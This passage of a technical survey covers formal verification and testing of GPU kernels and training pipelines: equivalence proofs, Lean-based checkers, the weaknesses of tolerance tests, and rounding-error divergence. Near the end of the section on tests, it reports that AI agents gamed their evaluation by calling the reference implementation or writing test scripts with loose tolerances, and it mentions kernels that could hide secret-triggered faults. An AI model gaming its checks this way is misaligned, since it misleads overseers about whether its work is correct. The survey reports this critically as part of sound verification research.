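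To compare two programs, the system puts both into one e-graph. If their outputs end up in the same group, the programs are equal. Proving this for the split product requires the rule that multiplying the pieces and adding the results with an all-reduce gives the same answer as multiplying the whole.

Scalify checks a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B within minutes on an ordinary machine. Much of its speed comes from checking one layer at a time and reusing the result when the next layer has the same structure. It detected and located 17 of 19 reproduced bugs and found five previously unknown ones in Amazon's frameworks. Zulkifli and colleagues point out that many production frameworks discard the detailed lineage that TrainVerify needs, and that a failed solver proof can be hard to trace back to a line of code.

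The method can prove only what follows from its rules. If a necessary rule is missing, a correct program fails the check and an engineer has to find out why. A false rule, unlike a missing one, can let an incorrect program pass, so someone has to make sure that every rule is correct.

### Thousands of threads, one formula

Both systems assume that a matrix multiplication kernel multiplies matrices correctly. Proving this is difficult because a GPU runs a kernel as thousands of threads at once. If one thread writes a value that another reads, and nothing forces the write to come first, the result depends on timing. Programmers prevent these data races with barriers, points where each thread waits until the others have arrived.

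*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents Volta, a tool that checks whether GPU kernels are equivalent by handling their threads and arithmetic separately. Volta reads PTX, the lowest-level GPU instructions that NVIDIA documents, so it works for kernels written in any language that compiles to PTX.

Volta runs the kernel with symbols in place of the input numbers. It runs each thread in turn until that thread reaches a barrier, and records which memory locations each reads and writes. If two threads use the same location between barriers and at least one of them writes to it, Volta reports a race. Driscoll and colleagues proved that if there is no race, the order of the threads doesn't affect the result, so Volta has to try only one order. They had a computer check the proof's central lemma.

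What remains is a comparison of two formulas. The researchers' example is softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities and is part of the attention operation. The plain version computes

yᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + …)

The fast version, which the widely used FlashAttention kernels rely on, reads the scores one at a time. It keeps the largest score so far, m, and a running total, d. When a new score v arrives, it computes m′ = max(m, v) and updates the total:

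d ← d × e^(m − m′) + e^(v − m′)

With two scores, d is 1 after the first. After the second it is e^(x₁ − M) + e^(x₂ − M), where M is the larger score. The first output is then

y₁ = e^(x₁ − M) / (e^(x₁ − M) + e^(x₂ − M))

Multiplying the top and bottom by e^M gives the plain version. Volta has to find such identities automatically. Driscoll and colleagues proved that a procedure can always decide whether such identities hold for a class of formulas built from polynomials and exponentials. Each of their benchmarks, including convolution, matrix multiplication and attention, took less than three minutes.

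This speed requires that the sizes of all tensors and the number of threads be known in advance, and that the kernel's execution path and memory addresses not depend on the data. Many fast kernels satisfy these conditions because programmers specialize them for particular sizes. But routing tokens to experts violates them because it depends on the data. Volta also doesn't support the asynchronous operations that the newest GPUs use to copy data while they calculate.

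*SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) lifts the restriction on asynchronous operations. In the kernels it covers, some groups of threads load data while others start calculations on special hardware and continue without waiting. Without correct synchronization, a kernel can read a result before the hardware has finished and produce wrong output, but only on runs where the timing is unlucky. SentryWard first proves that the kernel's synchronization imposes the same order of events in every possible schedule. This lets it check for races and compare formulas much as Volta does.

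Wu and colleagues tried the tool on 189 kernel configurations from 12 libraries and compilers. It verified 105, with a median time of 14.9 seconds, and flagged 64 for possible errors. Some of these errors were real and led to fixes in widely used libraries such as CUTLASS and vLLM. The tool can also find unnecessary barriers, and removing them made some kernels up to 15 percent faster.

### Letting agents write the proofs

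Automatic tools work only for the kernels their methods cover. A proof assistant such as Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks, can in principle handle any kernel, but somebody has to write the proof. In *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness*, Koska, Koska and Koska (2026) needed 34,034 lines of proof for kernels totaling 454 instructions, about 75 lines per instruction. They proved kernels correct that Volta excludes, including asynchronous kernels, one that routes tokens between two experts, and one whose threads take their next job from a shared counter. Their proofs for matrix kernels cover every size that meets the stated conditions. But they wrote the kernels by hand for this purpose, and real compiler output would be harder to verify.

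AI agents make such long proofs practical. An agent can be careless or even dishonest without doing much harm, because a wrong proof fails the check. In *ProofWright*, Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2025) had agents use existing verification tools on AI-written kernels. On the easiest level of the KernelBench benchmark, they proved 74 percent of the kernels free of data races and illegal memory accesses. They could prove only 14 percent equivalent to the specification, and all of those kernels handled each element separately.

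A year later, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, proved much more complicated kernels equivalent. Their specification is the version of an operation in PyTorch, a standard machine learning framework. People define the behavior of the GPU and of each instruction in Lean in advance, and a fixed program, which no agent can alter, translates the kernel into those terms. The proof then has three parts:

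- **No data races.** Lean checks that no two threads conflict between barriers. The model of the GPU can then run threads one after another without changing the result.
- **A clearer version of the kernel.** An agent regroups hundreds of separate instructions into loops and blocks. It has to prove that the regrouped program does the same as the original.
- **Equivalence.** Agents prove that each block computes its part of the PyTorch operation, using induction for the loops.

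With the AI model GLM 5.3, LARK verified 10 of 12 kernels for single operations. The other two failed because the proofs were too hard for the agents, not because the kernels were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 verified all five kernels that combine several operations, including FlashAttention. The agents read 172.5 million tokens to verify FlashAttention, which is a lot for one kernel, but a kernel in a large training run may execute billions of times.

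Zhang and colleagues also put one error into each of 42 copies of verified kernels, and LARK rejected all 42. It had accepted the kernels before the errors were added, so it does not simply reject everything.

LARK verified nine of ten kernels from real software libraries and rejected the tenth for a data race. In that kernel, a thread reads a value that another thread may be overwriting, but then discards it, so the output is still correct. LARK rejects all races because it can't distinguish harmless ones from harmful ones. The nine proofs are also a little weaker than they sound, because the researchers adapted the kernels first, and nine of the ten adapted versions differ from the original in some detail of meaning, such as treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one.

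### When the old program is wrong

The drawback of using the old program as the specification is that a proof of equivalence guarantees that the new program has any bug the old one has.

TensorLean, a system from Columbia University and the security company CertiK, is used to prove that a kernel meets a written specification (Sutter, 2026, *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean*). Developers leave the kernel's source code unchanged and write a separate specification in Lean, stating what the kernel should compute and how large the numerical error may be. TensorLean compiles the kernel to PTX and determines which events must happen before others. It then expresses the final contents of memory as formulas and compares them with the specification. A proof establishes that the kernel has no data races, that it finishes, that its output is within the tolerance, and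 that it leaves all other memory unchanged.

The team checked 149 kernel instances, including every kernel of FlashAttention-2, -3 and -4, and proved 83 of them correct. The other 66 led them to 38 bugs, 23 of them in FlashAttention. One was a data race in FlashAttention-4 that had not appeared in 17,760 test runs. An engineer replacing an attention kernel would very likely choose one of these FlashAttention kernels as the reference.

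Writing a separate specification takes more work, though less than the size of the kernel code would suggest. TensorLean's specifications total 10,278 lines, against 151,285 lines of kernel source. A specification can be shorter because it states what to compute, such as a matrix product, without the steps that make the computation fast.

Comparing a changed kernel with the old program shows whether the change preserves behavior, while comparing it with a mathematical formula shows whether the kernel is correct. If an old bug always has the same effect, reproducing it preserves behavior for a training run already in progress, and fixing it is a behavior-altering change that may need its own evaluation. A program with a data race has no single behavior to preserve, so it can't serve as a reference.

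### Proofs over floating-point values

Nearly all these proofs treat numbers as real numbers, so they can miss differences that appear when a computer runs the programs. In the softmax example, the two versions are equal over the real numbers, but they give different results on a computer if both scores are 1,000. The fast version returns 1/2 for each. The plain version has to compute e^1000, which is too large for a 32-bit number, so it divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN ("not a number"), the value that computers use for undefined results.

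Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, reason directly about 32-bit floating-point values, which exposes differences that don't exist among real numbers. One AI-written kernel was supposed to replace negative values with zero, using the rule "if y < 0, return 0, otherwise return y". Floating-point formats have a negative zero, which isn't less than zero, so the kernel returned negative zero where the reference returns ordinary zero. This difference is usually harmless. A more serious mistake would be to use CUDA's standard maximum function, which returns 0 when it compares 0 with NaN. The reference passes NaN on, and engineers rely on NaN to notice failures.

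Functions such as the exponential are a problem because GPUs only approximate them and Lean has no exact description of the approximation. Browne and colleagues treat the exponential as an unknown function. If both programs apply it to the same input, the results must agree, whatever the function is. This assumes that both programs run the same implementation, which is true on one device but may not be between a CPU and a GPU. When an agent used a faster and less accurate exponential, the proof failed, as it should. A proof over the real numbers that treated both versions as the exact exponential would have missed the difference.

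With Claude Opus 5, the researchers proved equivalence for all 30 kernels they tried and memory safety for 23, with 22 passing both. But the equivalence proofs apply to a version of each kernel that runs one thread at a time, and the researchers didn't try to make the kernels fast.

A proof that two kernels produce identical floating-point values is the strongest kind, but it rules out most of the optimizations that engineers want to make. Floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions, so such a proof requires the new kernel to add in the same order as the old one. Driscoll and colleagues note that optimized kernels almost never match the reference bit for bit, because most optimizations change that order.

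TensorLean proves that the formulas agree exactly over the real numbers and then bounds the rounding error separately. A bound for one kernel rules out an implementation that is much less precise than its specification allows, but it doesn't determine how far two runs drift apart over thousands of steps.

The systems make these assumptions:

| System | Arithmetic | Sizes and control flow | Hardware |
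|---|---|---|---|
| TrainVerify | Real numbers | One fixed plan, with mostly regular operations | Not modeled |
| Volta | Real numbers | Fixed sizes, and a path that doesn't depend on the data | NVIDIA GPUs, without asynchronous operations |
| SentryWard | Real numbers | Fixed sizes, and a path that doesn't depend on the data | NVIDIA GPUs, with asynchronous operations |
| LARK | Real numbers | Declared sizes | NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, without asynchronous or atomic operations |
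| Proofs by Koska and colleagues | Real numbers | Any size that meets the conditions, and a path that may depend on the data | NVIDIA GPUs, with asynchronous operations |
| TensorLean | Real numbers, plus a bound on rounding | All threads and loop iterations | NVIDIA A100, H100 and B200 GPUs |
| Proofs by Browne and colleagues | 32-bit floating point | A small part of the CUDA language | Kernel treated as a sequential program |

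### What must still be trusted

Every proof depends on things that nobody has proved, including the reference and the formal statement itself. LARK's agents write the Lean version of each PyTorch operation. Zhang and colleagues test whether it matches PyTorch before any kernel arrives, but they don't prove that it does. If the Lean version were wrong, the proofs would be valid but would concern the wrong operation.

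A proof also depends on its model of the chip. NVIDIA's documentation of how its GPUs behave is sometimes ambiguous. Where it is, Koska and colleagues allow more outcomes than the hardware may produce, so they may fail to verify a correct kernel but are less likely to approve a faulty one. Zhang and colleagues compare each instruction in their model with a real GPU on random inputs. This is a sensible precaution, but a proof that covers all inputs then relies partly on tests of a random sample.

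A model can also leave things out. LARK's model gives every kernel unlimited memory, so it can't detect a kernel that writes outside its allotted space. This gap is significant because 19 of TensorLean's 38 bugs involved memory access errors.

Another compiler, ptxas, translates PTX into the chip's own instructions. Koska and colleagues state that their results assume ptxas is correct. Verifying its output would be difficult because NVIDIA documents the chip's instructions less fully than PTX. Compilers do make mistakes, and two of TensorLean's bugs were miscompilations. The risk is larger for proofs about higher-level code. TorchLean's *GPU and CUDA Boundaries*, the documentation of a Lean library for neural networks, warns that Lean does not inspect the code inside a compiled CUDA kernel.

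The proof checker may also have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean's checker, and that the developers dealt with several in August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, so users can check the same proof with several independent programs, and a false proof would have to pass all of them. Claude wrote one of these checkers and proved it consistent, under close human supervision.

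People can also misread a valid proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it. One useful test is to have Lean list the unproved assumptions a theorem depends on. Koska and colleagues, Browne and colleagues, and the LARK team all do this and accept only Lean's three standard axioms.

Finally, a proof about a chip's design doesn't cover an individual chip that is defective and occasionally adds two numbers wrongly. Zulkifli and colleagues suggest that if a verified model still performs badly, engineers can rule out software bugs and look for numerical errors or faulty hardware. That claim is too strong if only the graph was checked, because the kernels beneath it could still be wrong. Proofs for the kernels as well would leave far fewer possible causes, but only checks during the run can detect a chip that fails halfway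 through.

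## What do tests against a reference miss?

Proofs of equivalence are still rare, and most engineers test a new kernel instead. They run the old and new kernels on a few random inputs and accept the new one if its outputs are close enough to the old one's. KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks for AI models that write GPU kernels, has made one version of this test standard. It draws five random inputs of a single size and compares the outputs element by element. If the reference returns r and the new kernel returns y, every element must satisfy

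|y − r| ≤ a + a|y|

The tolerance a is 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit formats. KernelBench's developers chose these values empirically. They had little evidence of how errors of that size affect a model, according to *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026). Some tolerance is necessary because optimized kernels rarely match the reference bit for bit.

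### A kernel that returns only zeros

One KernelBench problem applies softmax to rows of 393,216 scores between 0 and 1. Each output is e^x divided by the sum of e^x over the whole row. Every e^x is at least 1 and less than e ≈ 2.718, so the sum is at least 393,216 and no output can exceed

2.718 / 393,216 ≈ 0.0000069

In *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, Martínez and Sorensen (2026) use this bound to prove that a kernel that returns only zeros always passes. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) measured correct outputs no larger than 0.00000402, so returning zero gives an error of at most about one twenty-fifth of the 32-bit tolerance.

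Zeros also pass one other problem among the first 60 at 32-bit precision, and three others at 16-bit precision. Agarwal and colleagues found this weakness because two wrong softmax kernels had passed in their own 16-bit experiments. One kernel applied softmax separately to each chunk of 1,024 scores in a row. Each of the 384 chunks summed to 1, so the row summed to 384 instead of 1. This kernel ran 1.741 times as fast as the baseline, and for two days the researchers considered it their best result. The other kernel wrote only 0.3 percent of its output and appeared to be 283 times as fast. They investigated it only because such a speedup is physically impossible for an operation limited by memory speed.

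They recommend dividing the error by the size of the correct output and requiring the result to stay below 2 percent. A kernel that returns only zeros then has an error of 100 percent. They also recommend checking known properties, such as whether each softmax row sums to 1, and measuring how much of the output the kernel wrote.

Martínez and Sorensen found that KernelBench's test also accepted a softmax kernel with a missing barrier, one that skipped half the output positions, and one that stored every value one place too far to the right. Yet it rejected a correct textbook kernel for multiplying a matrix by a vector. The textbook kernel adds the products from left to right and the reference uses another order, so their results differed by up to 53.5. When the researchers used a summation method that corrects for rounding as it goes, the difference fell to about 0.03. Changing the tolerance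 can't fix both problems, because a tolerance that rejects more wrong kernels also rejects more correct ones.

More elaborate testing systems also make both kinds of mistakes. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song et al., 2026) checked six of them on 716 kernels. Each system rejected 5.2 to 12.2 percent of the kernels that passed the paper's own audit. Of the kernels that each system accepted and the audit reached a verdict on, 51.7 to 66.9 percent failed the audit. The audit also fails kernels that call a forbidden library or distort the timing, and the collection includes kernels built as controls, so these shares don't measure how often kernels produce wrong output. For example, a kernel that secretly calls NVIDIA's matrix library breaks the benchmark's rules but would preserve a training run's behavior.

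### An audit of 2,638 accepted kernels

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, measured how often wrong kernels pass. They took 2,638 machine-written kernels, each with a recorded speedup, from a public collection. They treat the recorded speedup as a sign that the original system had accepted the kernel. They applied twelve tests, which they call gates. Two gates had nothing to examine, including the one for gradients, because these kernels only do the forward pass. The table shows how often kernels failed each of the other ten, counting only kernels to which the gate applied.

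| What the gate requires | Kernels that failed |
|---|---|
| NaNs and infinities in the input lead to the same ones in the output as in the reference | 34.2% |
| Correct values on varied inputs, including zeros and very large or small numbers | 23.6% |
| Correct values for other input sizes | 18.1% |
| A 32-bit running total when the inputs are 16-bit | 13.8% |
| Sums within a bound derived from rounding | 13.7% |
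| Correct values in one 32-bit and two 16-bit formats | 11.3% |
| Same treatment of extremely small numbers as the reference | 9.3% |
| Correct sums on inputs designed to expose a bad order of addition | 5.3% |
| Identical output on five repeats | 4.9% |
| Output on the same device as the input | 1.8% |

Of the kernels, 62.1 percent failed at least one gate or failed to run, and 39.5 percent, or 1,043 kernels, had a fault that would be unacceptable at any tolerance. These kernels replaced a NaN or infinity with an ordinary number, gave different answers on repeated runs, reused memory that still held an earlier result, crashed, or didn't run at all. One matrix multiplication kernel had a recorded speedup of 4.04 times because it returned the same piece of memory on every call.

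Most of the 39.5 percent comes from one gate. Of the 1,043 kernels, 868 hid a NaN or infinity, and without that gate the total falls to 229 kernels, or 8.7 percent. Whoever wrote these kernels may never have meant them to handle such inputs. Shah and Shrestha reply that each kernel is supposed to replace a particular PyTorch operation, so that operation's behavior is the standard. That is the right standard for a behavior-preserving change, and hiding a NaN can hide the first sign of a failure from engineers. But a healthy training run produces no NaNs, so most of these kernels would do no harm until something else went wrong. The 8.7 percent is more relevant to a healthy run, and even that includes kernels that fail to run, which an engineer would notice immediately.

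The researchers used several controls to check that their gates were fair:

- The gates rejected 19 kernels that the researchers had broken on purpose.
- All seven kernels that the researchers had written and checked themselves passed. This is weaker than it sounds, because they had used six of the seven to set the tolerances.
- They added errors of known size to correct kernels. Each tolerance they tested this way was above the normal rounding error and below the error of a wrong kernel, though one only narrowly.
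- Their copy of KernelBench's test agreed with the original code on 98.5 percent of 1,030 kernels.
- They examined 31 disputed kernels by hand. Sixteen were clearly broken, eight were wrong only under a strict tolerance, and seven were outside the audit's scope.

KernelBench's test accepted 1,487 kernels that the gates rejected, and rejected only 14 that the gates accepted. A stricter test would produce the same imbalance, so it doesn't support Shah and Shrestha's conclusion that their gates aren't merely stricter. Better evidence is that 958 of the 1,487 kernels failed a requirement that involves no tolerance.

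The rates also depend on who or what wrote the kernels. In a second collection, from the company Sakana AI, 20.2 percent of 213 kernels failed when the researchers disregarded number precision. Most of the kernels that failed worked only for certain input sizes, and just one returned wrong values in the ordinary test. A kernel that works for only one size is acceptable in a training run if someone checks that the run uses only that size.

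### Choosing inputs that can fail

If a fault affects a fraction p of the inputs, n independent random tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault that affects 1 percent of inputs, five tests all miss it 95 percent of the time, and a thousand tests about 0.004 percent of the time. This is true only if the tests draw from all the inputs the kernel will receive.

For example, a GPU kernel for softmax may handle a row in blocks of fixed size, and the last block may be only partly full. The kernel has to fill the gap with −∞, because e^(−∞) is 0 and adds nothing to the sum. A buggy kernel might fill it with 0 instead, which adds e⁰ = 1 to the sum for each empty position. Suppose three scores, all 0, go into a block of four. Each probability should be 1/3, but the buggy kernel returns 1/(3 + 1) = 1/4. Its output is correct when the scores fill the block exactly, so a test that uses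 only such sizes will never find the bug.

Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted this bug and eight others in a set of 24 kernels, leaving 15 correct. A test with one fixed size accepted all nine buggy kernels. Sarkar's alternative is fuzzing, which tries many random inputs and deliberately includes awkward sizes such as 1, 3 and 1,025. It caught all nine buggy kernels and accepted all 15 correct ones. The softmax bug appeared in none of ten tests with regular sizes, but in six of ten with awkward ones. Fuzzing also classified every kernel correctly on five types of GPU, using a set with one more correct kernel and one more buggy one.

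Sarkar wrote the bugs for this study to imitate common mistakes by language models, so the results don't measure how often real kernels contain them. Some of the bugs should also have been easy to catch. One kernel omitted a factor of 1/2 from the GELU function, which doubled every output. Sarkar explains that the fixed-size test missed this bug because its tolerance was larger than the error. When the correct output is 1, the error is also 1, which exceeds KernelBench's tolerance. The softmax bug is stronger evidence, because a test that uses the wrong sizes misses it even with a strict tolerance.

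Random inputs are very unlikely to find a fault that somebody has hidden. Martínez and Sorensen point out that it would be trivial to write a kernel that computes softmax correctly unless the input contains a particular secret value. If that value is one specific 32-bit pattern, a random pattern matches it about once in four billion tries.

### What a tolerated error does to a model

Even a kernel that really stays within the tolerance could change a model's answers. Wang and colleagues put 1,160 published kernels that had passed the KernelBench test, one at a time, into 13 language, image and speech models. They ran 2,739 comparisons, each between a model with its original kernel and the same model with a replacement.

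In 55.28 percent of the comparisons, at least one answer changed. The median share of answers that changed was 0.07 percent, and accuracy stayed within half a percentage point in 94.7 percent of comparisons. But in 11 cases accuracy fell by more than 50 points. In the worst case, the score of the language model Gemma-4-E4B on a four-option multiple-choice test fell from 67.0 to 5.5 percent, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing. In two similar cases with the same model, a new kernel for the last layer left at least one option with an infinite or undefined score on 840 of 1,000 questions. A third kernel for that layer, which had passed the same test against the reference, changed no answers.

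When a kernel changed at most 1 percent of a model's answers, 95.5 percent of those changes were on questions where the model's top two options had been within 0.05 of each other in probability. Kernels that changed more than 10 percent of answers also changed most of the answers the model had been confident in.

Wang and colleagues then kept the original kernels and added random noise to their outputs. In a larger Gemma model, noise of at most 0.01 changed 73.6 percent of answers when added after one of the normalization steps, which rescale values between layers. The same noise in the last layer changed none. This is a good reason not to use one tolerance for every operation. It doesn't show that the last layer is safe, because half of the real replacements for that layer in the same model lowered accuracy by more than one point. Random errors tend to cancel out, whereas a faulty kernel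 can make the same error every time.

All these tests used finished models on one type of GPU. They don't measure what the same kernels would do to a training run, where an error in one step affects the weights used in the next.

### Testing a whole pipeline

A pipeline can also fail in places that kernel tests don't cover. Plumbline, Amazon's validation system, therefore tests each stage separately, from preparing the data to serving the finished model. Wen and colleagues use five kinds of reference: the files of a model's official release, the settings and recipes that a framework's developers publish, results known from a formula, independent implementations or recomputations, and the run's own saved state. None of these references comes from the code under test, since an earlier run of the same framework could have the same bug.

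In one test, Plumbline fills every weight with NaN before loading a model, so any weight the loader skips is obvious. To test whether a trained model is exported correctly, it trains for one step with a learning rate of zero, which should leave the weights unchanged, and checks that the exported file matches the original bit for bit. For some tests, it also plants a fault in a copy of the input and accepts the result only if the test catches the fault.

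Gradients can't match exactly, so Plumbline compares the difference with measured noise. It runs one training step on the model's first few layers and computes

s = ‖g − r‖ / ‖r‖

where g is the gradient from the framework, r is the gradient from a 32-bit reference on a CPU, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. Plumbline also measures s between two runs of the unchanged recipe, and between a 16-bit and a 32-bit run of the reference. A group of layers fails if its s is more than four times the larger of these two noise levels. For example, if r is (3, 4) and g is (3, 4.05), then s is 0.05/5 = 0.01. With noise levels of 0.002 and 0.003, the limit is 0.012, so the layers pass.

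Wen and colleagues found errors of up to 3.44 times the noise in unchanged recipes with no known defect, and at least 4.35 times the noise in steps that had a known defect and failed the test. The limit of four times the noise falls between these figures. But the second figure excludes defects too small to fail the test, so it can't be used to estimate how many faults the test misses.

The table shows which part of the process first found each of Plumbline's 61 problems, 32 of which were silent.

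| Found first by | All problems | Silent problems |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of data, loading, saving, export and the optimizer | 26 | 23 |
| Comparison of gradients for one step | 10 | 6 |
| Reading the code | 4 | 2 |
| Running the full recipe | 21 | 1 |

Running the full recipe revealed crashes, stalls and unstable training, but almost no silent problems. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed this check. The loss for a model called GLM-5.3-Flash left out the token that marks the end of a reply, so the model was never trained when to stop. After a restart, the same model's optimizer also had the wrong step count, which changed the loss by up to 3.7 percent, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02 percent. In another model, splitting the work across eight GPUs multiplied some gradients by eight.

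The most dramatic case involved gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 32 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. The loading code transposed one weight matrix in each expert, swapping its rows and columns. If a matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), multiplying it by the vector (1, 1) gives (3, 7), but its transpose gives (4, 6). The experts' matrices are square, so they kept the same dimensions and no size check failed.

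Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. A model that gave equal probability to each of OPEN-1B's 128,256 tokens would have a loss of about 11.8, so this model was doing worse than guessing. But its loss fell during training, and the run passed the convergence checks, which tested whether training was stable, not the loss itself. A comparison of first-step losses like ATTUNE's would easily have caught the error if someone had a correct run to compare with. Plumbline's AI agent instead noticed the problem while reading the conversion code, and the gradient test confirmed it.

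Plumbline's gradient test needs an independent implementation of the model as a reference. The software library that the researchers used had none for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so they did not judge its layers. If a framework runs the same model code as the reference, the test can't detect a bug in that code. The test also covers only one step of a few layers, so it may miss a fault that appears only at the model's full depth.

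### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Google has used AI-written optimizations in training Gemini, its family of AI models. AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind, uses language models to propose programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best ones. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes using the agent to speed up an important matrix multiplication kernel in Gemini's training.

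Novikov and colleagues limited what AlphaEvolve could change. A large matrix multiplication has to be divided into tiles small enough for the chip's fast memory, and the best tile size depends on the matrices and the hardware. AlphaEvolve wrote only the rule that chooses the tile size, not the multiplication itself, so they describe the kernel as correct by construction. They collected matrix sizes from the kernel's users, gave AlphaEvolve half of them for its search, and kept the other half to check that the rule also worked well on unseen sizes. They scored each rule by the kernel's running time on Google's own AI chips.

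The new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average than the expert-designed rule did, and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. These figures are consistent if the kernel took about 5 percent of training time, since a 23 percent speedup cuts the kernel's running time by 1 − 1/1.23, or about 19 percent. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the work took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. Google put the rule into production.

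Restricting the agent to choosing tile sizes rules out many of the faults in this section. The agent can't make the kernel return zeros or skip part of the work, because it never edits the kernel's code. But the output is still correct only if the existing kernel is correct for every tile size the new rule might choose, including sizes that nobody used before. If the kernel has a bug like the one with the partly full softmax block, a new tile size could expose it. Different tiles can also change the order of additions, so even a correct kernel is guaranteed to give the same result only in exact arithmetic, not bit for bit.

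Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models while also improving the model's quality. A purely behavior-preserving change can improve quality only by leaving time for more training, so some of the changes may well have altered what the model learns.

### What tests offer that proofs don't

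Tests take little time and effort. When a training run on eight machines ran out of memory, Wen and colleagues reproduced the failure on one machine in about three minutes and found the cause with half an hour of one machine's time. By comparison, TrainVerify took 47 hours to prove its largest plan correct. An engineer can also test a kernel without writing a formal specification, and can repeat the test whenever the code changes.

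Tests also run the real program on the real chip, so they cover the compiler, the driver and the hardware, which most proofs assume work correctly. When Amazon first ran one model across several machines, training never finished its first step. All the GPUs were busy and no error appeared, but one exchange of data was still waiting on a single GPU. A proof that the plan for splitting the work is mathematically correct wouldn't reveal that problem, or cover the data preparation, checkpoint conversion and restarts that accounted for 27 of Plumbline's 61 problems.

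Some faults still require a proof to find, such as the data race that TensorLean found in a kernel that had passed 17,760 test runs. A large training run involves billions of executions, so a fault that occurs once in a million would occur thousands of times.

Martínez and Sorensen combine the two methods. Their AI agents first write a kernel and run KernelBench's test, which quickly exposes most mistakes. The agents attempt the much more demanding proof only if the kernel passes. They produced kernels with proofs for all 100 problems on KernelBench's first level, although 86 of the proofs ignore rounding error. The researchers had to prevent the agents from controlling the test. Early on, some agents had called the PyTorch reference instead of writing a kernel, and others had written their own test scripts with tolerances loose enough for their kernels to pass.

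## Does rounding error undermine equivalence?

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps only about seven significant digits, so in that format

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Near 100 million, neighboring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so the 1 in the first line disappears in the rounding.

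Most speedups that engineers call "exact" reorder sums in this way, for example by changing tile sizes or parallel layouts. The effect is usually much smaller than in this example. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured a difference of 0.003 percent in the output of one operation from cuDNN, an NVIDIA library that doesn't fix the order by default. But once the weights of two runs differ at all, the runs start the next step in different states, and the proof by induction that whole runs are equal no longer applies to the actual bits.

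### From one step to a thousand

Suppose that rounding adds a difference of at most e to the weights at each step, and that a training step stretches any existing gap between two runs by a factor of at most K. The gap is at most e after one step and Ke + e after two. After T steps it is at most

e (1 + K + K² + … + K^(T−1)) = e (K^T − 1) / (K − 1)

With K = 1.01 and T = 1,000, the bound is about 2.1 million times e. If e is one ten-millionth, the bound is 0.21, larger than many of the weights in a typical network. Over the 80,957 steps of OPEN-1B, the multiplier would have 352 digits, so the bound would be too large to rule anything out.

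The factor K depends on the shape of the loss. With a single weight w, a learning rate of 0.01, and a loss of w²/2 (a valley), each step replaces w with 0.99w, so gaps between runs shrink and the accumulated error never exceeds 100e. If the loss is −w²/2 (the top of a ridge), each step replaces w with 1.01w, so gaps grow. A real network has both shapes in different directions, and the bound has to cover the worst direction at every step, so only experiments can show how far real runs diverge.

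### What happens after a tiny perturbation

Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier twice with identical settings, except that they changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. After one pass over the data, the accuracies of the two networks differed by 0.18 percentage points. After three passes they differed by 10.42 points (41.27 versus 30.85 percent). By the end of training both were about 90 percent accurate.

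They then trained 100 networks for each of several sources of randomness. When only cuDNN's order of operations varied, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.22 points, and two networks disagreed on 10.5 percent of the test images. When only the random initial weights varied, the figures were 0.23 points and 10.7 percent. Rounding differences alone produced about as much variety as new initial weights. A single-layer network, however, stayed close to its unperturbed copy throughout training. Its loss has no ridges, so small differences between the copies are unlikely to grow.

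Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied when the divergence happens. They trained an image classifier, copied it at a chosen moment, slightly changed the copy's weights, and continued training both with the same data and random draws. After training, they measured the loss of networks whose weights lay on a straight line between the two. If the loss rose along that line, a barrier separated the two networks.

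A barrier between two networks doesn't prove that they behave differently. The network y = vux returns x when u and v are both 1 and when both are −1, but halfway between those settings both weights are 0 and the network always returns 0. Kwok and colleagues therefore checked whether the networks had learned the same units in a different order. Rearranging the units to match didn't lower the barriers, and the networks' internal activations also differed.

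In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, changing one weight at the start of training created a barrier. The same changes had much less effect after 0.5 percent of training, and halfway through, only very large changes had any. The distance between the weights didn't grow exponentially, as the bound would allow. These results suggest that training is most sensitive to changes in its first steps, but Summers and Dinneen found that networks still varied almost as much when randomness began after 50 of 500 passes. Summers and Dinneen introduced new randomness at every later step and measured the spread in accuracy, while Kwok and colleagues made a single change and measured barriers. Rounding error is tiny, like the change Kwok and colleagues made, but it recurs at every step, like the randomness in Summers and Dinneen's experiment.

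When already trained language models were trained further, earlier and larger changes again produced higher barriers. But Kwok and colleagues found cases in which longer initial training made the model more sensitive.

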